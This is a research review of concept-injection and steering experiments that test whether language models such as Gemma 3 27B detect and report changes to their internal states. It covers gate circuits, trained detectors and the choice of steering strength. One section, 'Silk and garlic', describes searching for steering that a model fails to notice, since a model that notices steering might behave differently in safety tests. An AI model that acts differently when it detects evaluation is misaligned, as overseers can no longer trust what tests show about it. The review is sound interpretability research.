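Failure on the odd-prompt trials of the three-way test is surprising because the evidence for the correct answer is in the prompt. Anyone who has been told that the researcher sometimes manipulates the prompt, and who then reads something like "Everything you must say relates to sushi", can classify the trial without access to the model's activations. A model that fails here has either overlooked the text or failed to connect it with the options, and neither is a failure of introspection. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and a model with better reading comprehension would probably do better on these trials whether or not it could monitor itself.

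A model could also pass the rest of the test by combining a crude detector with reading the prompt. Suppose it has a single internal signal that something is unusual, and it can check the prompt for strange instructions. If the signal is off, it answers "no intervention". If the signal is on, it answers "prompt manipulation" when the prompt is strange and "injection" when the prompt is ordinary. The model would then classify all three rows of the earlier table correctly, although its only information about its own state is the generic anomaly signal that Singh and colleagues wanted the test to rule out. Success would therefore show that the model can combine an anomaly signal with the text to infer a cause, which is more than Llama did, but not that the signal itself distinguishes causes.

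A harder version would hide the manipulation from a careful reader, but this runs into a limit that Singh and colleagues concede in a footnote. Some prompts will probably produce internal states much like those produced by an intervention, so it is not clear that a model could tell the two apart in general. Take the extreme case. Let h₀ be the state at some token after a neutral prompt, and h₁ the state there after an obsession prompt. A researcher who adds the difference to the neutral run gets

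h₀ + (h₁ − h₀) = h₁

and any later computation that depends only on this state must give the same result in both runs. To tell them apart, the model would have to consult other tokens, which again means checking the text.

Real injections are rarely so exact. They tend to push the model's activations outside the range that prompts produce, which gives the model something to detect. Its success would then depend on how unnatural the injection was. If a model passed at a steering strength of α = 8 but failed at α = 1, the test may have measured that unnaturalness rather than the model's knowledge of its own thoughts.

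Singh and colleagues do not think that a behavioral test could settle whether models introspect, even without these problems. They accept that the standard test measures privileged access, since an outsider who sees only the text cannot know which trials the researcher steered. But they think it lacks evidence of second-order computation, a process that takes a representation of the model's own processing as its input and is distinct from that processing. In people, task performance and the ability to judge it can vary separately. Two people can be equally accurate at a task while one is much better at sensing when she is wrong, and interfering with prefrontal regions can damage confidence judgments without affecting performance.

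The equivalent in a model would be an intervention that disrupts its reports about a state but leaves the state's ordinary effects intact. Suppose researchers disabled a set of components, and steering towards sushi still made the model talk about sushi, but the model no longer reported an injection. Those components would be candidates for a monitor. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to gate and evidence-carrier features that implement anomaly detection, which gives researchers specific parts of the network to disable.

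## What inside the model produces the report

Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce its reports of an injection by altering components and checking whether the reports stopped. They injected 500 concepts, with 100 trials each, at layer 37 and strength 4, the settings at which the model most often both detected and named the concept.

Gemma reported an injection in 38.2% of these trials on average, and never when there was none. The rate was at least 90% for 55 concepts and zero for 63. For example, the model always reported an injection with "garlic" and never with "silk". It still reported injections when the prompt rewarded detection but penalized any mention of a concept. This counts against the playwright account, in which the model answers "yes" so that it can talk about the injected concept.

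### From the injection to the "no"

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every token separately. Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output from a steered run into an unsteered one. Replacing whole attention layers had little effect on detection.

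To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate an MLP with a large set of features, few of them active at once. A feature with activation a adds a times a fixed direction w to the residual stream, so its direct push on the answer is

a w · (u(yes) − u(no))

where u(yes) and u(no) are again the output directions for the two words. The researchers took the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "no" and called them gates. The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, responds in ordinary text to the lead-up to an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "oh no".

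This gate is most active when nobody steers the model. Its activity falls as steering gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it, so a plot of activity against steering strength looks like an upside-down V. The correlation between its activity and the absolute steering strength is −0.851. Two other leading gates show the same shape, with correlations of −0.617 and −0.872.

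A single transcoder feature cannot produce this shape, because its activation is a weighted sum with a threshold applied, which can only rise or only fall along any one direction. Other features must respond to the injection first. Macar and colleagues looked for features that suppress the gates and become more active as the injection gets stronger. They found hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", most densely in layer 38, just after the injection. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is "granite", and others respond to interjections and informal phrases.

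Two carriers that watch the same direction from opposite sides are enough to show how the shape arises. Let s be the part of the concept vector that lies along that direction. The carriers output max(0, αs) and max(0, −αs), which add up to |αs|. If the gate starts at g and each unit of carrier activity lowers it by c, then

gate = max(0, g − c|αs|)

With g = 10, c = 2 and s = 1, the gate's activity is 10 without steering and 2 at a strength of 4 or −4. Across six concepts in Gemma, disabling all the carriers at strength 4 raised the top gate's activity from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Concepts that the model rarely detects, such as "monuments", suppress the gate less.

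### Switching the gates back on

In their main causal test, Macar and colleagues reset the gates in steered runs to their values without injection, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They call this ablating the gates, although it restores the gates' push toward "no" rather than removing it. In the reverse test, setting the gates to their suppressed values in runs without injection led the model to claim it detected an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials.

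Individual carriers had weaker effects. Resetting all 441,000 identified carriers gradually reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Copying their steered values into normal runs raised detection only to about 10.5%.

The researchers ran the same tests on the 200 features that push hardest towards "yes", and neither resetting nor copying those had a measurable effect. This suggests that the gate results aren't just a consequence of selecting features that push towards "no". Steering this model seems to produce a "yes" mainly by suppressing the gates.

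Resetting the gates affected naming much less than detection. When the researchers wrote the claim of detection for the model and let it fill in the concept, accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This is close to the separation Singh and colleagues ask for, because the reset stops most reports of an injection but leaves the concept largely available.

The same gates may also support the model's "no" to factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. This is plausible because the gates respond to "oh no" in ordinary text. If they are part of a general mechanism for answering "no", steering that suppresses them should weaken every "no". Measuring the gates while a steered model answers factual questions would test this.

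Zou and colleagues object that Macar and colleagues rely on transcoders, which only approximate the model's computation, and on a language model to judge the replies. Zou and colleagues use neither in their own study of localization, and they also found components that control whether the model reports anything at all.

### More than one direction

Perhaps the concepts that Gemma detects are simply those whose vectors lean towards "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by dividing the concepts at a detection rate of 32%. They took the direction d from the average undetected concept to the average detected one, scaled it to length 1, and split each vector into a part along d and a remainder r:

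v = (v · d) d + r

Then they exchanged one part at a time with a concept from the other group.

| Concepts | Detection, unchanged | With the other group's part along d | With the other group's remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Swapping the part along d and swapping the remainder had effects of similar size, so d is not all that matters. If it were, the first swap would have turned one group into the other, and the second would have changed nothing.

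They also subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference in both directions, A − B and B − A. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of detectable concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones. A detector that checks a single direction cannot fire for both. Lindsey's experiment with reversed vectors had shown only that the overall rates were similar, whereas this one showed that some individual vectors worked in both directions.

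Vector length does not explain the differences between concepts either. Longer vectors were detected slightly less often, with a rank correlation of −0.151. The researchers multiplied every vector by 4, and the original lengths typically differed from the average by only about a fifth, so the size of an injection could still matter over a wider range.

However, a purely introspective account does not easily explain the direction d. The logit lens links one end to "facts" and "knowledge" and the other to "confused" and "ambiguous". When the researchers steered along d during unrelated conversations, Gemma became more enthusiastic and assertive and less cautious. An assertive model may be readier to claim an injection, and the reply to "chocolate" is not cautious, opening with "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes." Macar and colleagues accept that a push towards affirmative answers may contribute. They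 also computed the same difference between the two groups at layer 45, after the model had processed the injection. Steering with this layer-45 direction also made the replies express more surprise, which suggests that the network has by then turned the concept vector into something like a signal of novelty.

A general loss of confidence could also explain "yes" answers under steering in either direction, because it depends on the disturbance and not on its sign. But it would make "yes" at most as likely as "no", so something else must contribute for the 55 concepts with a detection rate of at least 90%.

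### Where the default "no" comes from

The base version of Gemma, trained only to predict text, claimed an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in 39.5–41.7% of trials with one at strengths up to 4. Its answers therefore didn't help distinguish the two kinds of trial.

To find out what changes during later training, Macar and colleagues turned to OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good replies, still left many false positives. They almost disappeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model pairs of replies and trains it to favor the better one over the worse one. The researchers then repeated this stage themselves with 5,000 pairs and several variations:

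| Training, starting from the fine-tuned version | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| DPO with the original preferences | +14.4 points |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitating only the preferred replies | −13.5 |

A negative score means that the model claimed an injection more often when there was none than when there was one, which can happen because the judge counts incoherent replies as denials. Leaving out any one subject, such as math, code or safety, still gave a score of at least +8.3. The contrast between better and worse replies mattered, whatever their subject.

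Lindsey's comparisons left open whether later training teaches a model to use information about its state or just makes its "no" consistent enough for an injection to disrupt. The gates are evidence for the second possibility, because their upside-down V is much weaker in the base model. The researchers examined the base model with transcoders trained on the finished one, and these may fit the base model poorly. But replacing whole MLP outputs, which requires no transcoder, revealed no critical layer in the base model. DPO is not the full explanation for Gemma, since adding it to the base model produced a score of at most +4.6, compared with +38.2 for the released model.

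Training also teaches models to refuse requests, and this may suppress reports of injections. Macar and colleagues computed a refusal direction r from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, and removed some or all of it at each layer:

h′ = h − k (h · r) r / ‖r‖²

where k sets how much they removed. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and detection with the correct name from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from zero to 7.3%. The researchers used strength 2 because this version of the model lost coherence at higher strengths.

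A greater willingness to say "yes" could produce this gain without any improvement in sensitivity. Going from 10.8% to 63.8% multiplies the odds of a claim by about 15. The same multiplication would raise a false positive rate from 0.5% to 7.3%, and a rate of 0.5% can easily look like zero in a modest number of control trials. So removing refusal may have made the model say "yes" more readily in both conditions without helping it to tell them apart. That fits the researchers' view that the model already had the information and was not reporting it. The gates kept their shape, so they are not merely part of the refusal mechanism.

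### Self-monitoring or a response to disturbance

A gate that closes when researchers inject garlic, trees, or differences between concepts in both directions holds little information about what was injected. It resembles the anomaly detector that Lindsey proposed, but his detector compares the current state with what is normal in the context, and the carriers may not make that comparison. A feature for astronomy should be active both when the model reads about stars and when someone injects "constellations", and an anomaly detector would have to treat the two cases differently.

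Prompts could test whether the circuit responds to strong activity from any source or depends on the context. A passage about stars that drives the same carriers as hard as the injection does would close the gate in the first case and leave it open in the second. The obsession prompts of Singh and colleagues would be a good place to start, since they make a concept prominent without steering.

The circuit's gates are active on ordinary text, and steering turns them down. Many carriers also have an ordinary subject. The circuit therefore does not look like a hidden pathway that only an intervention can activate. But an injection at four times the natural size may push the carriers to levels or combinations that no text produces, so the circuit's response may still be unusual.

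Tang and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a mechanism for reporting injected states also works for natural ones. In the second part of their study, they overwrote a neuron's value at random during training and rewarded the model for reporting the new value, which removed most of the causal bypassing. They then disabled attention heads one at a time. The heads that mattered for reporting natural values overlapped with those that mattered for overwritten values far more than expected by chance, but the two sets differed. Disabling the most important heads for natural values impaired reports of overwritten values more than disabling the most important heads for overwritten values impaired reports of natural ones. Heads that shifted attention to the altered token when the inserted value was large were more common among those that mattered for overwritten values. If Gemma resembles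 these small models, a circuit that researchers find by injection is only part of what a model would need to report its ordinary states.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the model has a genuine anomaly-detection mechanism, and they note that concept injection is highly artificial. Their evidence supports a detector of disturbances along directions that the network uses, but it does not yet show that the model represents the disturbance as a fact about its own state, as Lindsey's metacognitive criterion requires.

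### Models trained to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injections, using 500 concepts. They injected each vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way up the network. On 121 new concepts, Qwen2.5-32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false positives. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

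They had predicted a sharp threshold from a simple statistical model. If natural activations vary around their average with covariance Σ, the best possible detector has a signal-to-noise ratio of

α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

The ratio grows with strength and is larger for directions in which natural activations vary little. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was 0% at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

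The formula also implies that a detector tuned to one kind of vector can miss another of the same length. To test this, Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same concepts by other methods, scaled them to equal length and compared their directions with those of the training vectors:

| Method | Cosine with the training type | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.937 | 96% |
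| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.287 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.241 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

Rivera and Africa call the result a geometric detector, as opposed to a generic anomaly detector. The model also answered "no injection" to 94% of random vectors, which they take as a sign that it responds to meaning. But an eighth of its training examples paired random vectors with the answer "no injection". Random vectors alter the activations too, so the model had learned to report some interventions and deny others. It recognizes a familiar family of vectors but does not detect in general whether someone has altered its state.

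The researchers traced this recognition through the layers of Gemma 2 9B. At the injection layer, the changes caused by different concepts pointed in different directions, and their cosine with a common "detection direction" was about 0.2. By the last layer, the cosine was about 0.75. A formula, Av + b, fitted to other concepts, predicted the final change well. When the researchers added the predicted change at the last layer, the probability of a detection report was 0.503, compared with 0.502 after normal steering and 0.326 when they added the original vector there. For "anger", the final change pointed strongly towards "Yes" and away from "No", unlike the original vector.

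So training had produced a route from concept vectors to "yes". Any yes-or-no report has to end in a push towards one of the words, so this route isn't in itself a flaw, but it makes it essential to check whether a steered model also says "yes" to other questions.

### A perfect score that does not transfer

Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman ran that check on Gemma 3 27B in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They trained the model with vectors at their natural size (strength 1), added only to the prompt. They also varied the wording: in some trials the model had to answer "east" for an injection and "west" for none. On 50 new concepts, it detected every injection and raised no false alarms. A second version, also trained to name the concept, was right in 84.6% of injected trials.

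The researchers trained the model through adapters, small sets of added weights whose capacity depends on a number called the rank. With low-rank adapters, a steered model was generally more likely to give a wrong "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether it needs to eat. A model can therefore score very well on detection partly by learning a bias toward answering "yes". This bias was smallest at rank 64, which the researchers chose for their final models, but they tested for it with only 24 questions.

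Detection training hardly helped the model name what had been injected. On injected trials, the trained model was correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 0% for the untrained model with a suitable prompt. When trials with no injection were included, where the correct answer was that nothing had been injected, accuracy was 26.6% for the trained model and 25.9% for the untrained one. This supports the view that detection and naming use different mechanisms.

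Thompson and colleagues also tested for abilities that a language model should have if it represents its own states. They told Gemma to think about a concept, or not to, while it copied out an unrelated sentence. Neither kind of training significantly changed how closely its activations followed the instruction. They then injected a concept and asked whether it was living or nonliving. The version trained to name concepts answered "living" for "concrete", "symbols" and "spears". When asked for the opposite of the injected concept "champions", it answered "champions". These last two tests used only six concepts each, and training on short, fixed answers may have made the model worse at following new instructions. Even so, a model that could inspect the injected concept should be able to say whether it is living or nonliving.

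Training can make other kinds of self-report worse. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that they added permanently at layer 29 of Gemma. It raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points without adding false positives. But the model became worse at recognizing replies that someone else had written for it, identifying 16.1% of them instead of 36.3%. It was also less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers to exam questions. The trained vector contains a direction that favors "yes", and the researchers think the vector mainly makes the model report more assertively.

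Detecting an injection also does not help a model resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often than the originals, partly because the originals more often produced garbled text. Even so, the signal that leads to the report evidently does not correct the rest of the computation.

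### Preferences that nobody injected

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, avoid injection altogether. They trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character has a hidden weight p for each of five attributes, like price and noise, and prefers the option with the higher total:

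U(x) = Σ pᵢ xᵢ

where each attribute x is scaled to run from 0 to 1. The training examples contain only the choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model how heavily it weighted each attribute, and compare its answer with the weights they infer from its choices.

The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose according to the hidden weights before it could accurately report the weights it was using. After 1,000 training steps, the weights inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Nobody had altered its activations either, so steering could not have produced the accurate reports.

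Between these two points, the information about preferences moved five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this information has to be available early enough for the model's existing machinery to put it into words. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to describe its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. Injections at late layers may be hard to report for the same reason.

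They then looked for a sign of grounding that does not depend on reading the report. For 32 new characters, they trained one adapter on the accurate 32-billion-parameter model and a matching one on the inaccurate version. For each adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. Their average cosine similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. When they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other, accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

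The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method cannot yet tell whether an individual model reports faithfully. All the accurate reporters came from one starting model and all the inaccurate reporters came from another, so some of the difference in scores may be due to the starting model.

It is also debatable whether these reports are introspective. The model describes its weights in a conversation where it has made no choice, so it cannot be observing a decision as it happens. It may have learned that Gregor Samsa dislikes noise and use this fact both to choose and to answer. The report would then be grounded in the same stored information as the choice, as Atkinson and colleagues require, but that information would be knowledge about a character that the model can also apply to its own behavior. Unlike this method, concept injection tests reports about a state that is present when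 the model makes the report.

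## Choosing a strength that changes the state without disrupting the output

Atkinson and colleagues did not need injection because they had trained the preferences into the model. Researchers who want to test reports about a temporary state still have to inject one and choose how strongly. If the injection is too weak, the model may have nothing to report, but if it is too strong, it changes the model's answers to everything, so a "yes" about the injection is little evidence that the model detected it. The test needs a range of strengths between these extremes, which may not exist.

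### Reading a strength sweep

In a strength sweep, a researcher repeats the same test at several injection strengths and plots how often the model reports an injection. To interpret that curve, the researcher also needs to plot how far the injection changes the model's internal state and how much it disrupts output unrelated to the injection.

The change in state is easy to measure in an uninformative way. At the injection layer it is

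‖(h + αv) − h‖ = α‖v‖

which is a straight line whatever the model does with the injection. It is more useful to measure the change some layers later, where the network may have amplified or absorbed it, or to divide it by the change that ordinary text causes at the same place.

Suppose two models give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Strength | Unrelated answers that change | Garbled replies | Model A reports an injection | Model B reports an injection |
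|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 40% | 1% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 55% | 16% |
| 8 | 60% | 70% | 20% | 25% |

Model B reports injections only once its other answers start to change, as expected if disruption causes the reports. Model A already reports injections at strengths where its other answers are normal, as expected if it detects them internally. Its reports become rarer at strength 8, but most of its replies are garbled by then, so the drop is little evidence about detection.

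The shape of the report curve alone is much weaker evidence. Rivera and Africa predicted a sharp threshold for their trained detectors and found one, but a plain push towards "yes" produces a threshold too. If the logit difference starts at −8 and each unit of strength adds 2, the probability of "yes" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(8 − 2α))

This gives 2% at strength 2, 12% at strength 3, 50% at strength 4 and 88% at strength 5. The push grows steadily from the start, but counting answers shows almost no effect at first and then a steep rise. Scoring control questions in logits at the same strengths would reveal the push.

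Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, turns the reasoning about disruption into a formula. Let D be the divergence between the model's next-word probabilities with and without the intervention, so that D is zero when the intervention leaves them unchanged. The detection margin is the rate of reports with an intervention minus the rate without one. The quantity of interest is the margin that remains as D approaches zero:

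m₀ = lim (D → 0) [ p(yes, with intervention) − p(yes, without) ]

If m̄ is the average margin over all strengths, then λ = 1 − m₀/m̄ is the share of that margin Ferrara attributes to leakage, in which the altered state directly influences the report. A model with an average margin of 40 points and a margin of 10 points at negligible divergence would have a leakage share of 75%. D has to be measured on text other than the report, because a change from "no" to "yes" is also a change in output. If D included that change, m₀ would be zero by definition.

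Ferrara altered activations in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, without using concept vectors, and asked the models whether their computation had changed. In the two models he tested at several strengths, ranking runs by the models' reports placed an altered run above an unaltered one 50.07% of the time, where chance is 50%. A linear probe on the same activations detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in the other model. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B that he fine-tuned for the task made no errors in 200 trials, so the question and scoring could measure detection when it occurred.

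On essentially every trial, the original Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed, but its confidence in that answer was lower when Ferrara had altered its activations (an AUROC of 0.647). He sees this as a signal that affects the confidence rating but not the answer. It could equally be the general loss of confidence that Sridharan found under steering. Confidence ratings for unrelated answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

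### A normal answer from an abnormal state

At strength 2 in the invented table, the model writes normally, but its internal state may still be one that no text would produce. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how large this mismatch can be. They used function vectors, which researchers make by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task.

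One of their tasks was translating English words into Spanish. A correct prompt gave ten examples, such as "dog" with "perro". A shuffled prompt paired the same words wrongly, so that "dog" might come with "gato". Adding the function vector to the last token of the shuffled prompt made the model much more likely to translate correctly. If the vector works by recreating the state that the correct prompt produces, then copying in that state should work too, and so should a vector of the natural size. Shih and colleagues compared the effects with those of copying in the natural activations at the chosen layer and every later one:

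| Change to the last token | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, shrunk to the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The output was still a correctly translated word, with no sign of trouble. Coherent text is therefore not evidence that the state behind it is natural.

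These ratios do not apply to Lindsey's experiments. His vectors are differences between natural activations, so at strength 1 they have the natural size, at least on the kind of token where he recorded them. Shih and colleagues also tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen for a strong effect. The natural state may be spread over several tokens or layers, which would be enough to make copying one activation fail.

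This result also makes it harder to find an injection that is gentle but still changes the model's state, because the vector did almost nothing at its natural size. If a model fails to report an injection of that size, it may be unable to introspect, or the injection may have faded before anything in the model could respond to it.

Shih and colleagues also describe a way to check that an edit has changed a model's state and not just its answer. They trained a model to solve a puzzle by writing down its position after each move, then edited the activations at one written position without altering the text. The model applied the next move to the edited position in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, which a vector that only favored a particular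 answer could not cause.

The equivalent for an injected thought would be a question whose answer depends on the concept, such as whether the thing is edible. Thompson and colleagues used a question of this kind, whether the thing was living or nonliving, and their trained model made several mistakes.

### One number, three doses

To look for a safe range, it would help to combine sweeps from different studies, but "strength 4" can mean very different things. Take an activation of length 100 and a concept vector of length 25, at right angles to each other:

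| What the study multiplies by 4 | Length added | New length | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept vector as recorded | 100 | 141 | 45° |
| The concept vector scaled to length 1 | 4 | 100.1 | 2° |
| A vector scaled to the activation's length | 400 | 412 | 76° |

The largest addition is a hundred times the smallest. Lindsey uses the recorded vector, as do Lederman and Mahowald, and Rivera and Africa. Hahami and colleagues scale it to length 1, and Zou and colleagues multiply by the activation's length. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) also sets strengths relative to the average activation, and reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation to have the desired effect. On that evidence, an addition of length 4 in this example would probably do very little.

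The same coefficient can also give different doses within one study. *Angular Steering* (2025) points out that the right coefficient depends heavily on the length of the activations at each layer. If activations are ten times as long at layer 25 as at layer 2, a vector of fixed length gives a tenth of the relative dose at layer 25, and a plot of detection against layer partly reflects this difference in dose. The dose also depends on the number of injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added their vector at 22 layers in a row, so up to 22 copies can accumulate on each steered token.

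If a study published the lengths of its vectors and activations, others could convert its scale. But norm-matched random vectors are a weak control because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently. Ferrara adjusts the random direction until it changes the next-word probabilities as much as the real intervention does. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two divergences were 0.231 and 0.234. In Mistral-7B, the random direction's divergence was about 40% too high, and the other six models had only random directions of length 1.

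In earlier experiments, concept vectors caused reports at lengths where random vectors did not, perhaps only because random directions hardly affect later layers. If a concept vector still caused more reports than a random vector matched to disrupt the output equally, disruption could not explain the difference. Ferrara's models reported neither kind of vector, so his experiment could not test this.

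Many studies, including those by Singh and colleagues and Zou and colleagues, choose the steering strength by its results. Zou and colleagues preferred a lower strength only to break ties. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can do the task at all, but it doesn't identify the lowest strength at which the model can do it. That lowest strength best separates detection from disruption.

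### Where the garbled replies go

Dropping unreadable answers raises the detection rate, which can create a false trend when the researcher compares injection strengths. Suppose the model reports an injection in 20 of 100 trials at every strength, while garbled replies rise from none to 60. The detection rate among coherent replies then climbs from 20% to 50% (20 of the remaining 40), so stronger injections appear easier to detect even though the model reports them equally often.

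Dropping garbled replies is defensible because a single word repeated over and over is not a denial. Counting them as failures assumes that the model would have denied every one of those injections had it stayed coherent. At the strength with 60 garbled replies, the rate for a model that stayed coherent could be anywhere between 20% and 80%. The data support only that range, which narrows only at strengths where coherence is high.

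Lederman and Mahowald drop incoherent replies and keep a strength in their main results if at least 5% of replies are coherent at every layer. With 821 concepts, if only 5% of replies were coherent at a given layer and strength, about 41 would remain. If the model reported an injection in 22 of those, the detection rate would be 54%, even though those 22 replies came from under 3% of all trials.

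Their highest figure, 53.9% for Qwen at layer 30, is probably not inflated much, because Qwen stays mostly coherent at early and middle layers unless the steering is very strong. Results from later layers are more doubtful, because Qwen's coherence dips sharply at layers 65 to 75. That range includes layer 70, where Qwen most often named the right concept, and some of that peak may come from having fewer replies left to count.

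They also require at least 25% detection at the best layer, so Llama's results at strengths 3 to 6 appear only in an appendix. This makes sense for studying how detection works when it occurs, but it removes the low end of a strength sweep, where the model is least disrupted and the competing accounts differ most.

A tiny effect can change sign depending on how unreadable answers are scored. Ferrara measured detection with d′, which compares the rates of true and false reports and is zero when they are equal. d′ was +0.004 when he dropped every pair of runs with an unreadable answer, and −0.122 when he counted unreadable answers as no evidence of detection. He therefore takes neither figure as evidence of detection.

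### Silk and garlic

In 2026, a researcher searched Gemma 3 27B for settings at which steering visibly affects the model's writing but the model does not report the steering. The researcher wanted such settings because a model that notices steering might behave differently in a safety test. The researcher also measured steering, coherence and reports at the same settings, which few introspection studies do.

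For each layer, the search first found the highest strength at which the model still passed its checks, then tested fractions of that maximum. This amounts to yet another strength scale, one defined by what the model can tolerate. A setting had to pass three gates:

- A judge model rated the coherence of its replies above 7 out of 10.
- It answered at least 75% of short questions correctly, such as 17 × 23.
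- It dealt properly with at least 75% of factual questions, such as why the Moon has phases, whether or not the injected concept turned up in the answer.

A judge measured the effect of steering by scoring how much of the concept appeared in replies to four open prompts, such as a request for a short story. One of the four asked the model to describe what it noticed about its own thinking, so this measure overlaps a little with introspection.

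Even within one model, the strength at which steering became noticeable varied by concept. With "silk" at layer 29 and 85% of the maximum strength, the model never reported the concept, although the effect was 48.2%. That corresponds to an average score of about 5 out of 10, at which the concept is a visible theme. With "garlic", the model reported the concept more than 90% of the time at almost every setting with an effect above 30%.

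However, a "report" here means only that the model named the right concept, because the researcher had prefilled the claim of detection. Silk's score of zero means that the model never completed the sentence with "silk". Without steering, it almost always completes the sentence with "apple", so it may well have said "apple" here too, even while some part of the network registered the injection. Garlic's 90% could come from topic leakage rather than detection. At several settings, the model denied an injection when it could answer freely but named the right concept after the prefilled "yes".

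*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) uses the same kind of prefilled answer to test Nemotron and Mamba-3, which carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. An injection eight times as long as an average activation moved "lightning" from rank 18,967 to first in one model's predictions and from 25,338 to first in the other's. Mamba-3 named 49 of 101 concepts and Nemotron named 93 of 99. The paper concludes that a model can identify inserted content when prompted to report it, and explicitly does not claim that the model detects the intervention unprompted.

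Still, the simplest version of topic leakage doesn't easily explain the silk result. Steering made silk a theme in the model's stories but could not get the model to write the word in a blank that asked for a concept. However, the model has a strong default answer for the blank, while a story has room for many words, so leakage may need stronger steering to show up in the blank. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* had already found that, at one fixed setting, this model always reports garlic and never silk when free to answer. The search suggests that a similar contrast in naming holds across many layers and strengths.

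The search covered only three concepts, chosen because the model's earlier detection rates for them differed. The third, "wrists", had too few trials to give a reliable result at any setting, and the error bars on the other two are wide. Each setting normally had 30 reporting trials, and zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 10%. The same procedure failed on Qwen3-32B, which named the right concept once in 14,040 trials. Steering also hardly affected that model's writing, with an effect of at most 5.6%, so these trials are weak evidence about whether it can detect steering.

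### Keeping the state within its normal range

Instead of looking for the right strength of ordinary steering, researchers can change the way they steer. The simplest adjustment is to restore the activation's original length after adding the vector:

h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

If the activation is rescaled to its original length after the injection, it turns towards the concept but does not grow. *A Coin Flip Per Token* uses this step as one of its protections for fluency, and *Angular Steering* gets the same result by rotating the activation within a plane. *Angular Steering* notes that many models rescale an activation before it enters a layer, so the next layer receives the same input either way. Restoring the length helps later, as further layers add their own results to the stream, because those additions would change a longer activation less. An addition of length 50 at right angles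 turns an activation of length 100 by 27°, but one of length 412 by only 7°.

Keeping the activation's length fixed would also defeat a crude detector that responds to length, apparently without losing much of the concept. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognize concepts in seven models. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only its length were close to chance. The paper still questions whether researchers should always keep the length fixed.

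A state of normal length can still point in an abnormal direction. Suppose the natural states for the days of the week lie on a circle. A straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the inside of the circle, where there are no natural states, while a path along the circle stays among them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering along such curves kept outputs close to those of the unsteered model, while steering along straight lines moved them far away.

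*Why Steering Works* (2026) describes the same problem with a simple model in which the output becomes less valid as steering moves the state away from the natural region. At higher strengths, the state may come close to that region again. The strength that gives the most natural state may therefore not be the smallest one, and testing strengths in small steps could find it.

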